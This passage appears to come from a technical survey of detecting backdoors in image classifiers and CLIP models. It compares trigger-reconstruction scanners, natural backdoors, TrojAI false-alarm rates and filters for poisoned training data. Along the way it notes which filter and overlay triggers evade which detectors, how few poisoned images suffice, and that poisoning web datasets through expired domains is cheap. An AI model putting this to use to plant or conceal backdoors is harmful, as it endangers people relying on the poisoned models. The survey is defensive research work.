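The four older scanners came within about 13 points of UNICORN on patches, overlays and waves, but were more than 20 points behind on every filter. They all use pixel masks and patterns, so changing their other settings would probably not close the gap.

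A high success rate could also mean that UNICORN can fool any model, even a clean one, so the detection test matters more. The test used 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each trigger, and flagged a model if the recovered trigger for any label worked on more than 90% of images. For the 1977 filter, UNICORN classified 97.5% of the models correctly, while the other scanners scored between 50% and 57.5%. It found all 20 filter backdoors and raised one false alarm. For patches, it scored 95%, the same as Neural Cleanse and slightly below K-Arm.

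This test did not include an overlay, but the recovery rates suggest what the result might have been. Wang and colleagues recovered triggers for an overlay and three filters on eight CIFAR-10 network designs and three ImageNet ones, 44 combinations in all. The recovered trigger would pass the 90% threshold in all but one, an overlay on an ImageNet model, which reached 87.75%.

Both the wider search and the limit on activations seem to be necessary. Without that limit, UNICORN's average success rate on one network design fell from 94% to about 65%. But adding the limit to Neural Cleanse only raised its detection accuracy on the 1977 filter from 52.5% to 55%, because it still could not represent the filter.

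UNICORN needs the model's weights and ten clean images per class. It takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse, which is already slow on models with many labels.

### BEAGLE: learning the limits from captured images

BEAGLE derives its limits from real attacks, whereas ABS, FeatureRE and UNICORN use limits chosen in advance. It needs a few triggered images that someone has already caught, perhaps after noticing strange errors in a deployed model, and uses them to check other models for the same kind of backdoor.

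For each attacked model, BEAGLE, a method by Cheng, Tao and colleagues, starts with about ten captured images, 100 clean ones and a generative network that produces realistic pictures. It splits each captured image into an estimate of the clean picture and an estimate of the trigger. The model must label the clean estimate correctly, and the trigger estimate must fool the model when applied to other images. Combining the two estimates must also reproduce the captured image. BEAGLE refines them over repeated rounds, using each estimate to improve the other.

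BEAGLE tries two formulas and keeps the one that works better. One is the usual mask and pattern, and the other computes each new value as a weighted sum of the nine old values in a 3×3 square, plus a constant. The weights can differ from pixel to pixel, although BEAGLE encourages nearby pixels to have similar ones. For a 32×32 colour image, this second formula therefore has 30,720 adjustable numbers, far more than ABS's filter formula.

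The second formula treats each colour separately, so it cannot exactly reproduce a conversion to black and white. An approximation may be enough, since retraining a backdoored model with a recovered Gotham trigger reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 5%.

BEAGLE then groups similar triggers and uses their typical properties to set limits for a scanner. In one example, the masks of captured patches had an average sum of 1,317, so the scanner penalises masks with sums below about 1,030 or above about 1,600. Neural Cleanse has no lower limit and always scores a smaller mask as better. A lower limit could help with overlays, whose masks are large.

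The table shows the percentage of models that each scanner classified correctly in the test with 20 clean and 20 backdoored models per trigger. BEAGLE built its scanners from three other models for each kind of trigger.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | ABS | ABS, filter setting | BEAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 88 | 93 | 80 | 98 |
| Nashville filter | 55 | 68 | 90 | 93 |
| Toaster filter | 45 | 58 | 60 | 88 |
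| Warping | 65 | 65 | 55 | 95 |

BEAGLE's advantage is largest for Toaster and warping, which ABS's formula does not fit. It also raised ABS's accuracy on overlays from 85% to 93% on CIFAR-10 and from 90% to 100% on traffic signs. On the sunset-style backdoor, accuracy rose from 58% to 92%.

The comparison favours BEAGLE because only BEAGLE had been given examples of the right kind of trigger. The comparison is evidence that BEAGLE can find more backdoors of a known kind. A buyer who faces a new kind of filter and has no captured images cannot use BEAGLE this way.

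Simply applying the captured triggers to a new model worked less well. It classified 83% of the Nashville models correctly but only 58% of the warping models, because attackers use different versions of the same trigger on different models.

### Detecting a backdoor without rebuilding the trigger

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, avoided the problem of choosing a formula by not reconstructing the trigger at all. A classifier computes a score for each label before it converts the scores into probabilities. For each label c, MM-BD searches for the input x, which need not look like a real picture, that maximises the margin

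g_c(x) − max g_k(x), over all other labels k

where g_c(x) is the score for label c. In other words, it measures how strongly the model can ever prefer c to every other label. The search starts from 30 random images and keeps the largest margin it finds.

The target label's margin should be unusually large because the same trigger appears in every altered training image, while pictures of birds or cars vary a great deal. A simplified, linear model shows why. Suppose the score for label c is w_c·x, and training makes the correct score exceed the others by at least τ on every training image. A clean image x of class s then satisfies

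w_s·x − w_t·x ≥ τ

The attacker adds a pattern v to the same image and labels it t, so the model must also satisfy

w_t·(x + v) − w_s·(x + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two lines gives

w_t·v − w_s·v ≥ 2τ

The pattern has to outweigh the evidence for the true class and still leave the target label ahead by τ, so on its own it favours the target label by at least 2τ. This argument requires the same pattern to be added to images from all classes, as with some faint whole-image triggers. It doesn't directly apply to a filter, whose effect differs from image to image.

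To decide whether the largest margin is suspicious, MM-BD fits a statistical distribution to the margins of the other labels. With K labels, it calculates

p = 1 − H^(K−1)

where H is the share of the fitted distribution that lies below the largest margin. It flags the model if p is below 0.05. With ten labels, an H of 0.99 gives p ≈ 0.09, so the model passes. An H of 0.999 gives p ≈ 0.009, and MM-BD flags it.

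MM-BD needs only the model, not clean images. The MM-BD paper reports high accuracy on five main patterns: two kinds of patch, a single changed pixel, a semi-transparent patch of noise, and a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image. It also reports success against warping, and that Neural Cleanse did well on patches but failed on the single changed pixel. None of the five main patterns was a colour filter, so the evidence that MM-BD works on filters is indirect.

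A more recent method looks only at the last layer's parameters. That layer computes each label's score by multiplying the features by a set of weights and adding a constant called the bias. Training a model to give triggered images the target label may increase that label's weights, raise its bias or change how its weights are spread. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, found that these changes vary between models. In one ResNet18 model with an overlay backdoor, the target label's average weight was ordinary but its bias was the largest of any label.

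Their scanner, DFBScanner, therefore combines several measures of how unusual each label's weights and bias are, and compares the result with typical scores for clean models. The team tested it on more than 5,000 backdoored models with 20 kinds of trigger, including overlays. It detected 97.2% of them and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models. The other scanners that need no images detected fewer than 64.1%. DFBScanner takes about a millisecond per model, so a website that hosts thousands of models could check them all.

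This is by far the largest of these tests, and the result is strong. But the 97.2% is an average over many kinds of trigger, so it doesn't measure how well the scanner does on a particular filter. DFBScanner flags a model that looks backdoored and gives the likely target label, but it does not provide a trigger that the defender could look for in training data or use to test the model.

### Check what a "blended" result refers to

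Recent papers often report tests on "blended" triggers, but the word does not always mean a whole-image overlay. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), which tests detection from a model's weights, the "blended" trigger for CIFAR-10 is a 3×3 patch mixed in at a ratio of 0.2. It covers less than 1% of the image. The "blended" trigger in MM-BD's main tests is also a patch. A good result on such a trigger shows that a scanner can find faint patches, so a defender worried about overlays should check how large the pattern was.

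The content of an overlay may matter too. Jindal and colleagues used random noise as the overlay when they tested scanners on CLIP, so their results may not hold for an overlay of a cartoon or a photo.

Some recent methods for CLIP-type models still use a mask and pattern. *InverTune* (2025) states that this formula can reconstruct even whole-image transformations. As shown earlier, no fixed mask and pattern can reproduce a filter that raises contrast, so the claim can hold for such filters only if the search finds a substitute that sets off the same backdoor.

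The tests of filter scanners described here all used classifiers, so they are weak evidence of how well the scanners would find a filter backdoor in an object detector, a model that locates objects within a picture. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that most backdoors in object detectors use patches.

### Wider searches and clean models

The table compares the methods. The results come from different models and different filters, so they don't give a reliable ranking.

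| Method | Changes it covers | Main limits | What the defender needs | Results on filters and overlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | Filters made of one layer of weighted sums; patches with another setting | Must work through one neuron; SSIM | Weights, one clean image per label | Accuracy of 60% to 90% on filters |
| TOP | One small convolution; pixel changes in a separate search | Size of the convolution's weights | Weights, some clean images, some known clean and backdoored models | AUC of 0.79 to 0.92 on filters |
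| FeatureRE | Image changes that fix a few internal features | 5% of features; small change to the image | Weights, ten clean images per class | Accuracy of 93% on filters, 95% on a wave pattern |
| UNICORN | A mask and pattern in a learned form of the image | 10% mask; SSIM; trigger must override other features | Weights, ten clean images per class | Accuracy of 97.5% on one filter |
| BEAGLE | A mask and pattern, or weighted sums that vary across the image | Typical properties of captured triggers | Weights, clean images, captured images from similar attacks | Accuracy of 88% to 93% on two filters, 93% to 100% on overlays |
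| MM-BD | Does not reconstruct the trigger | None on the trigger | Weights | High accuracy reported for a faint whole-image pattern; no colour filter in the main tests |
| DFBScanner | Does not reconstruct the trigger | None on the trigger | Last-layer weights, typical scores for clean models | Detected 97% of backdoors across 20 kinds of trigger |

In methods that reconstruct a trigger, a wider search covers more of the filters an attacker might use, but it also finds more changes that fool clean models. The FeatureRE experiments varied how much the search could alter the image, using 20 clean models and 20 with a trigger that varies from image to image. With a limit of 0.05 on the mean squared error, FeatureRE missed two backdoors and raised no false alarms. Raising the limit to 0.35 let it find every backdoor, but it also flagged three clean models.

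BEAGLE's more flexible formula had a similar effect. It raised the average success rate of the recovered triggers from 53% to 96% on the sunset-style models, but also from 30% to 79% on clean models. The scanner flagged a model when its recovered trigger worked on at least 88% of images. This threshold still separated most of the models and raised no false alarms among the 30 clean ones. On reflection backdoors, which BEAGLE represents with a mask and pattern instead of weighted sums, false alarms rose from one to four, so a flexible formula is not the only possible cause of extra alarms.

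Loosening a limit can also make a search worse at finding the real trigger. Wang and colleagues compared the activations produced by the attacker's 1977 filter and by UNICORN's recovered version, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The similarity rose from 0.38 to 0.72 as they raised the limit on the mask from 1% to 10% of the converted image, then fell to 0.59 at 20%.

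## Deciding whether an alarm means a planted backdoor

A scanner can flag a model that nobody has tampered with, especially if its search is wide enough to cover filters. How strongly an alarm suggests a planted backdoor therefore depends on how often the same scanner flags clean models of the same kind.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A classifier learns whatever features separate the labels in its training data. In CIFAR-10, deer are the only class with antlers, so a model may label almost anything with antlers "deer". Liu and colleagues saw this when they ran ABS on clean CIFAR-10 models. In the worst of these models, ABS recovered the triggers mentioned earlier, which looked like antlers and worked on 80% of images. The equivalent for a filter would be a colour or texture typical of one class, such as the blue of the sea in pictures of ships.

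Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, call these weaknesses natural backdoors. They searched for them in 56 models downloaded from the internet: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two models that analyse software. To count as a natural backdoor in an image classifier, a single transformation had to send most images to the target label while leaving each picture recognisable to a person. A computer cannot directly check whether a person would recognise a picture, so the team limited the size of the change. They sorted image triggers into four classes according to the measure of size they used.

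| Class | What the search limits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | Number of pixels changed | Patches |
| II | Overall change to the pixels | Warping, faint patterns computed for each image |
| III | Largest change at any one pixel | Overlays, reflections, wave patterns |
| IV | Change in an encoder's features | Instagram filters, Cheng and colleagues' generated sunrise style |

A filter changes nearly every pixel, often by a lot, so a tight limit on pixel changes would exclude it. For class IV, the search passes the original and the altered image through a separate image encoder and measures the distance d between the two sets of features. It then looks for a change g that minimises

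L(y, f(g(x))) + λ·k·(d/β)^b

L, y and f mean the same as in the Neural Cleanse formula. The constants λ and k set the weight of the penalty, β is the distance limit, and b is greater than 1, which makes the penalty rise steeply as d passes β. With b = 4, for example, the penalty for a change at twice the limit is 256 times the penalty for one at half the limit. For Instagram filters, g is a single trainable convolution on the image. For generated styles, the convolution acts on an encoded version of the image, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture.

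Tao and colleagues found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. The table covers the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, with triggers meant to work on images of every class. For each model, the team tried five or six target labels and reported the highest ASR, in percent.

| Kind of trigger | Average ASR | Range | Models above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 88.3 | 75.9–95.5 | 11 |
| Overlay | 86.4 | 61.3–99.9 | 13 |
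| Instagram-type filter | 68.0 | 29.5–94.4 | 1 |
| Generated sunrise-type style | 89.8 | 74.1–98.1 | 11 |
| Warping | 31.5 | 18.9–46.4 | 0 |

Only one clean model had a simple filter that worked on more than 90% of images, the threshold UNICORN uses. When the search could redraw the picture through encoded features, it found a change that passed this threshold in 11 clean models. This suggests that a 90% success rate is stronger evidence of a planted backdoor when the recovered change is a simple filter than when a flexible network produced it. These counts are not false alarm rates for UNICORN or any other scanner, because each scanner has its own limits.

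Filters that only have to work on one class are easier to find in clean models. The paper reports an average ASR of 68.3% for these filters, but 19 of its 20 per-model rates are higher, and the 20 rates average about 81%. An alarm about a filter that only makes a model label cats as dogs is therefore weaker evidence of a planted backdoor than an alarm about a filter that works on every class.

The total of 315 probably overstates the problem. It includes "composite" triggers, which replace half the picture with half of another, such as a picture of an aeroplane. These worked almost every time, but a person might also be unsure what such a picture shows.

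Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the training data. They built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on five others with different designs. Most worked more than 70% of the time, although the class IV trigger for all classes flipped only about half of the images on three models. A defender can therefore test a suspected trigger on clean models trained on the same data. If it works on those too, it is probably natural.

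### Two suspicious models out of thirty

Liu and colleagues also ran ABS on 30 public models whose history they did not know. In two of them, it recovered triggers that worked on more than 85% of the images. The team reported suspicious behaviour in "at least one" of the 30.

This does not prove tampering. A rate of 85% is only slightly above the 80% that ABS reached on clean CIFAR-10 models. Tao and colleagues later found a more effective natural patch in an ImageNet classifier from the official website of the machine-learning library PyTorch. It covered 0.9% of the picture and sent 93.8% of 50,000 test images to one label. The planted patch they compared it with covered 4.6% of the picture.

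The two models cannot be counted as false alarms either, since nobody has shown that they were clean. To settle the question, an investigator would need the training data, or several clean models of the same design to scan for comparison.

A buyer may not need to know whether someone planted the trigger, because anyone with a copy of the model can search for it and use it either way. If the trigger works reliably and the application is sensitive, the buyer has enough reason to reject or repair the model. Proof of planting matters more when the buyer is deciding whether to trust the supplier's other models.

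### TrojAI: thousands of models with known answers

To measure false alarms, researchers need many models whose history they know. The largest public collection comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other test teams built the models, and research teams submitted detectors. The collection grew to 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). It includes object detectors, language models and game-playing agents as well as image classifiers.

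For the image classifiers, the test team pasted invented traffic signs onto photos of real roads. They added a trigger to some of the images, changed the labels and trained a model on the result. NIST's *image classification jun2020* describes round 1, in which every trigger was a single-coloured polygon on the sign. Round 2, described in NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, added five Instagram filters: Gotham, Nashville, Kelvin, Lomo and Toaster. The attacker altered between 1% and 50% of the target class's images. The models used more than 20 network designs, and all had an accuracy above 99%.

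*Round4 Is Now Live* (TrojAI, 2020) announced that a model could have several triggers and that a trigger could be set to work only under certain conditions. Round 11, the last for image classification, again mixed polygons and filters, with up to four triggers per model. NIST's *image-classification-sep2022* explains that a trigger might need the right colour, texture or position, so applying the wrong filter would have no effect. The team also put harmless triggers into the training images of some clean models and kept the correct labels. A detector that flagged any model trained on images with polygons would therefore raise false alarms.

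Entrants knew far more than a buyer would. For round 2, they received 1,104 models and were told which had backdoors. They also received the names of the five filters and, for polygon backdoors, an image of the trigger. For round 11, they received 288 models and 20 triggered images for each trigger. NIST kept the test models secret but drew them from the same distribution as the training models. An entrant could therefore learn what a model with a backdoor triggered by the Gotham filter typically looks like, whereas a buyer doesn't know which filter an attacker might have used.

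This probably explains a result that seems to contradict the tests described earlier. Reese and colleagues examined 96 of the better detectors from round 11, submitted by six teams, and found them more than 20% less accurate on backdoored models that had no Instagram trigger. The report concludes that filtering the whole image may be a worse way to evade detection than making a small local change. But it notes that entrants typically found filters with surrogate models, which stand in for the model under test, and used trigger inversion mainly for polygons. The result is therefore good evidence that defenders can detect familiar filters, but only weak evidence that they can detect unfamiliar ones.

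Detectors built for one round often did badly on models from other rounds. One team's round 3 detectors did well on that round but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. Another team's round 4 detectors also did well on round 2 and reasonably on round 3, so some methods generalise. Accuracy also depended on the number of classes. In round 11, it averaged 76% on models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on models with more.

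False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. The test team looked for clean models that at least half of the entrants had misjudged in their best submissions.

| Image-classification round | Clean models | Misjudged by at least half of the teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7 |
| 2 | 72 | 2 |
| 3 | 144 | 11 |
| 4 | 144 | 6 |
| 11 | 108 | 1 |

In round 4, the misjudged models tended to have stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. The team could not tell whether this caused the false alarms.

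They also tested whether round 11's clean models had natural triggers, by optimising patches to fool them. Large patches often worked, partly because they covered much of the sign. Small patches, similar in size to the planted polygons, never exceeded an ASR of 80%, excluding those that overlapped with a planted trigger's labels, while planted triggers worked almost every time. On this evidence, a small patch that works on nearly every image is probably planted.

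That rule may not apply to ordinary models. The test team had deliberately made its models accurate and resistant to adversarial changes. Tao and colleagues, by contrast, found natural patches that worked on more than 90% of images in over half of their CIFAR-10 models. The TrojAI experiment also used only patches, so it doesn't show how strong a natural filter trigger can be.

### What a 5% false alarm rate means

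Suppose that 1 in 100 models on a download site is backdoored. A scanner detects 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 models, it would give these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or 15%, are backdoored. Catching every backdoored model would raise this to just 17% if the number of false alarms stayed the same. In a test set where half of the models are backdoored, as in TrojAI, about 95% of the models the same scanner flags would be backdoored. A buyer who reads that figure in a paper could badly overestimate the chance that a flagged model they downloaded is backdoored.

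Lowering the false alarm rate makes a flagged model much more likely to be backdoored. If about 1% of models were backdoored, then at the rates reported for DFBScanner, 97.2% detection and 0.95% false alarms, about half of the flagged models would be backdoored.

A second scanner could help too. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, 77% of the models that both flagged would be backdoored. But scanners tend to be wrong about the same models. If six teams each flagged 5% of clean models at random, three or more would agree on only about one clean model in 450. In the five TrojAI rounds above, 27 out of 518 were misjudged by at least half of the teams. Some of the difference may come from teams with false alarm rates above 5%, but natural triggers would also mislead several scanners at once.

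Even so, combining different methods helped in round 3 of TrojAI, where a classifier that combined 17 detectors from three teams did better than one restricted to any single team's detectors. Learning how much weight to give each detector required models already known to be clean or backdoored.

How much a pass lowers the chance of a backdoor depends on the kind of trigger. In the example, the chance falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940. If all the backdoors were filters and the scanner detected only 17% of them, as Neural Cleanse did in several tests, the chance would fall only to about 1 in 114.

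### How to check an alarm

The most useful comparison is with clean models of the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same way, including any adversarial training. The defender runs the scanner on them with the same settings and number of images. If the suspect scores higher than 19 such models, the chance that another clean model would do the same is 1 in 20. TrojAI's image classifiers took 5 to 10 hours each to train on a high-end graphics processor, so training 19 models of that size would take roughly 100 to 200 hours. A buyer without the training data may have to use a few public models, which makes the comparison much weaker.

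The defender should then apply the recovered change to images and run them through the clean models. If those models also give the target label, the change is probably a natural trigger, or a filter strong enough to confuse any model. If it works only on the suspect model, a planted backdoor is more likely, although some natural triggers also fail to transfer between models. Finding a natural trigger doesn't rule out a planted backdoor, because the search may have missed the planted trigger. In Liu and colleagues' example, Neural Cleanse recovered an antler-like pattern for "deer" from a model whose planted backdoor led to "airplane".

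To be a reliable trigger, the change also has to work on images that the scanner did not use. Many scanners fit a trigger to ten or fewer images per class, and a flexible search can find a change that works only on those. Testing on a few hundred new images, none from the target class, gives a much better estimate of the success rate, which the defender can correct with the clean-model baseline described earlier. A change that works on the new images may still be natural, like the patch that fooled an ImageNet model on 93.8% of the test images.

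Next, the defender should compare the change with real images of the target class. A recovered patch may look like an antler or a wing, but a filter has no shape to recognise, so the defender has to compare it with the class's usual colours, contrast and texture. If a blue tint makes the model predict "ship", the cause may be blue in the training photos. If a sepia tint does, and few of the ship photos are sepia, a planted trigger is more plausible. This check can mislead, because an attacker may choose a colour close to the target class's own, which worked better in the hair-colour tests described earlier.

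Anyone who reports the results should give separate false alarm rates for the patch, overlay and filter searches. Three independent searches that each flag 5% of clean models would together flag about 14%. They should also say how many clean models they tested. One false alarm among 20 clean models is a rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%.

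## Finding altered images in training data

A defender who has the training data can search it for the altered images and remove them. This may mean finding a few hundred images among millions without knowing the trigger or the target label. Most methods first train a model on the suspect data, then use what it has learned to find the altered images.

### Counting labels and measuring pixels

Poisoning usually adds images to the target label, so a label with unusually many images might look suspicious. Chen and colleagues, whose 2017 face-recognition experiments introduced overlay triggers, considered checking for this but rejected the idea because some people in their clean data already had far more pictures than others.

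They also tried a simple outlier test. They averaged all the training images, measured each image's distance from this mean, and removed the farthest 5%. The test caught none of the altered images, but they ran it only on noisy copies of a single photo and on faces with blended-in glasses, not on whole-image overlays.

A short calculation suggests that overlays would pass this test too. Let d be a typical photo's distance from the mean image, and K the distance of the attacker's pattern from it. If the attacker blends the pattern into random photos at a ratio of α, their average squared distance becomes

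(1 − α)²·d² + α²·K²

This is larger than d² only if K is more than √((2 − α)/α) times d. That factor is 3 when α is 0.2 and about 10 when α is 0.02. If a typical photo's values differ from the mean by about 60, the pattern's values would have to differ from it by more than 180 when α is 0.2. That is impossible if the mean is a mid-grey of about 128, because pixel values range only from 0 to 255. Blending in a pattern therefore usually moves a photo closer to the mean, whereas this test detects images that are far from it.

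A filter that stretches contrast by a factor of 1.2 moves photos to only about 1.2 times their original distance from the mean, and many unedited photos are farther out than that.

### Spectral signatures

A trigger that is lost among the differences between ordinary photos may be much clearer in a trained model's activations, because the model has learned to rely on it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a search on this idea. They train a model on the suspect data and record each image's activations R(x) at one of the later layers. For each label, they subtract the average activations R̄ and find the direction v in which the images vary most. Each image then gets the score

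((R(x) − R̄)·v)²

Suppose 95 clean images lie at −1 or +1 along this direction, in roughly equal numbers, and five altered images lie at 10. The average is about 0.5, so the clean images score about 2.3 or 0.3, and the altered images score about 90.

The defender has to guess the largest number of altered images a label could have, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every label. If the guess is 250, it removes 375 images per label, most of them clean. The defender then trains a new model on the remaining images.

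Tran and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 altered images to a target class of 5,000. The method left 0 to 57 altered images in the data when 250 had been added, and at most seven when 500 had been added. The retrained models gave triggered images the target label at a rate within one percentage point of a clean model's. The method missed the most images in the attack that the model had learned least well, which had an attack success rate of 74%.

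All the triggers in these tests were small marks (a single pixel, an X or an L). The method's guarantee does not depend on the trigger's size, but it requires the altered images' activations to be far from those of the clean images. If σ² is the largest variance within either group and ε is the altered share of the label's images, the method is guaranteed to separate the groups when the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. The averages must therefore be about 8σ apart when 10% of the images are altered, and about 24σ apart when 1% are. The method may still work at smaller distances, but this is not guaranteed.

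### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that sorts images into groups instead of scoring them one by one. This team is different from the one behind the overlay experiments. The method reduces the last hidden layer's activations to ten numbers per image, then splits each label's images into two clusters. The model gives a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a trigger the same label, but for different reasons, so the two should end up in different clusters.

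The algorithm always produces two clusters, even for a clean label, so the defender must decide whether one of them is altered. Comparing the clusters' sizes is a quick check. In the team's tests, clean labels split between 50/50 and 70/30, while a label with 15% altered images usually split 85/15. A slower check worked best, in which the defender trains a new model without the suspect cluster and uses it to label those images. If the model gives most of them a label different from their current one, such as "stop sign", the cluster is probably altered.

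On handwritten digits with 10% of each class altered, the clusters separated altered from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% when clustering the raw pixels. The image triggers were again small: a pattern in the corner of a digit and a Post-it on a traffic sign.

A filter could make the retraining check unreliable, because clean models also misclassify many filtered images. If the filter happens to shift these errors towards the target label, the new model's predictions may match the false labels.

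Chen, Carvalho and colleagues also suggest averaging the images in each cluster so that a person can inspect the result. This could work well for overlays, because the faces or objects blur together in the average while a fixed pattern stays at its full blend ratio. At a ratio as low as 0.02, the defender would need several hundred images and a contrast boost to see the pattern. The average of a cluster of colour-filtered images might show a tint.

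### Altered images do not always separate

Later tests found that altered and clean images can overlap at the layer these methods examine. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) found this overlap on German traffic signs with both a patch and an overlay of random noise at a ratio of 0.1. They also applied activation clustering to images given to an already trained model. It caught every overlay image on CIFAR-10 but also flagged 31% of the clean ones. It caught none of the overlay images on the traffic signs.

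*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested activation clustering on training data at a poisoning rate of 10%. The table shows the percentage of altered images that activation clustering found, next to the results for the paper's own method, also called FLARE. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photos in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Trigger | Activation clustering | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 99.5 | 100 |
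| CIFAR-10 | Overlay | 0.0 | 100 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Patch | 0.0 | 100 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Overlay | 46.5 | 100 |

The CIFAR-10 overlay result is the opposite of what Jebreel and colleagues found on the same dataset, but the two experiments used different poisoning rates and tested different images. At a 10% poisoning rate, the target label also has about as many altered images as clean ones, so cluster size is little help in identifying the altered cluster. Neither result shows whether activation clustering catches overlays in general.

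Hou and colleagues argue that the separation appears at different layers for different attacks. FLARE therefore takes an extreme value from every feature map in every hidden layer, leaves out the last few layers if they split the clean images by class, and divides the whole dataset into two clusters. It treats the tighter, more stable cluster as altered, because the altered images share a trigger. On clean data, it wrongly removed 0.01% of CIFAR-10 and 2.9% of Tiny-ImageNet. It found 94% to 98% of warped images in the standard attack, but the tests did not include a colour filter and used a 10% poisoning rate, which is far above what many attacks need.

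Images with subtle triggers can also be hard to separate from clean ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single changed pixel on CIFAR-10, although spectral signatures had removed most such images in the 2018 tests.

An attacker can also weaken the separation on purpose. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *TraceGuard* that such attacks can still plant the backdoor, and researchers have shown this with triggers that include a variant of the overlay. So a dataset that passes one of these tests may still be poisoned.

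### Whole-image triggers in CLIP's training data

Spectral signatures and activation clustering sort images by label, but many large datasets have captions instead. CLIP learns from such data and classifies images by matching them to text. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and training moves each image's features toward those of its caption and away from those of other captions.

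*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) gives the most direct evidence on finding whole-image triggers in this kind of data. Huang, Erfani and colleagues trained CLIP on the 2.3 million captioned web images they could still download from the CC3M collection. For each attack, they added a trigger to a small share of the images and replaced those images' captions with ones about a banana. The triggers included a 16×16 patch, the Nashville filter and a Hello Kitty overlay. They measured how often CLIP labelled ImageNet photos containing the trigger "banana".

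They looked for the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack worked well. With ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the image encoder, the patch reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, or about 230 images. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the Nashville filter reached an ASR of 78.7% and the overlay 75.9%. With ViT-B-16, a transformer that reads the image as a grid of small squares, Nashville reached 41.4% and the overlay 95.8% at the same poisoning rate.

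The difference between poisoning 0.01% and 0.1% of a dataset could matter to an attacker. Web datasets often consist of links to images, so someone who buys an expired domain can replace the images it used to host. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of such a dataset would cost about $10, and 0.1% about $10,000.

### Why a rare altered image stands out

CLIP places the altered images together in a region of their own, away from the clean ones. Huang and colleagues look for such images by measuring how far each one is from its neighbours. The k-distance of an image, written d_k below, is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) compares an image's k-distance with those of its k nearest neighbours:

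SLOF(q) = average of d_k(q) / d_k(o), over the k nearest neighbours o of q

In this example, a single number describes each image, and k is 2. Five clean images lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an altered one lies at 10.

| Image | Two nearest neighbours | k-distance | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, at 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, at 4 | 3 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered, at 10 | 4 and 3 | 7 | (7/2 + 7/1) / 2 = 5.25 |

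Both measures pick out the altered image. SLOF also accounts for clean images that are naturally spread out, such as photos of unusual subjects. If a group of them lay 5 apart, one in the middle would have a k-distance of 5, not far below the altered image's 7, but a SLOF of only 1.

The altered image stands out because it has no altered neighbours. If a second altered image is added at 10.1, the first image's k-distance falls only slightly, to 6, but its SLOF falls to about 2, the same as for the clean image at 4. If a third is added at 10.2, the first image's k-distance drops to 0.2, lower than for any clean image.

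Even at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, CC3M would contain 2,300 altered images, enough to give each one many altered neighbours. The method avoids this by comparing each image only with a random batch of 2,048. At a rate of 0.1%, such a batch contains two altered images on average, and at 0.01% it usually contains none. Huang and colleagues use the 16 nearest neighbours (k = 16), so most of them have to be clean.

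This explanation is incomplete, because the patch remained easy to find at higher rates. At 5%, a batch contains about 100 altered images, yet k-distance separated them perfectly from the clean ones. So the altered images must have been farther apart than clean images usually are. At 10%, SLOF became much less accurate, but raising k to 256 restored its accuracy. The team varied the rate only for the patch.

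### Detection results by trigger

The table gives the AUC, in percent, for ranking altered images above clean ones, where random guessing gives 50. Cognitive Distillation looks for the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output. SafeCLIP is a training method that first divides the data into safe and risky examples, and its AUC is for that step.

| Image encoder | Trigger | Poisoning rate (%) | k-distance | SLOF | Cognitive Distillation | SafeCLIP |
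|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Patch | 0.01 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 97.2 | 83.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Nashville | 0.1 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 46.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Overlay | 0.1 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 57.0 |
| ViT-B-16 | Patch | 0.1 | 98.5 | 96.4 | 8.4 | 85.9 |
| ViT-B-16 | Nashville | 0.1 | 99.1 | 97.7 | 95.4 | 61.8 |
| ViT-B-16 | Overlay | 0.1 | 99.7 | 88.4 | 96.4 | 47.6 |

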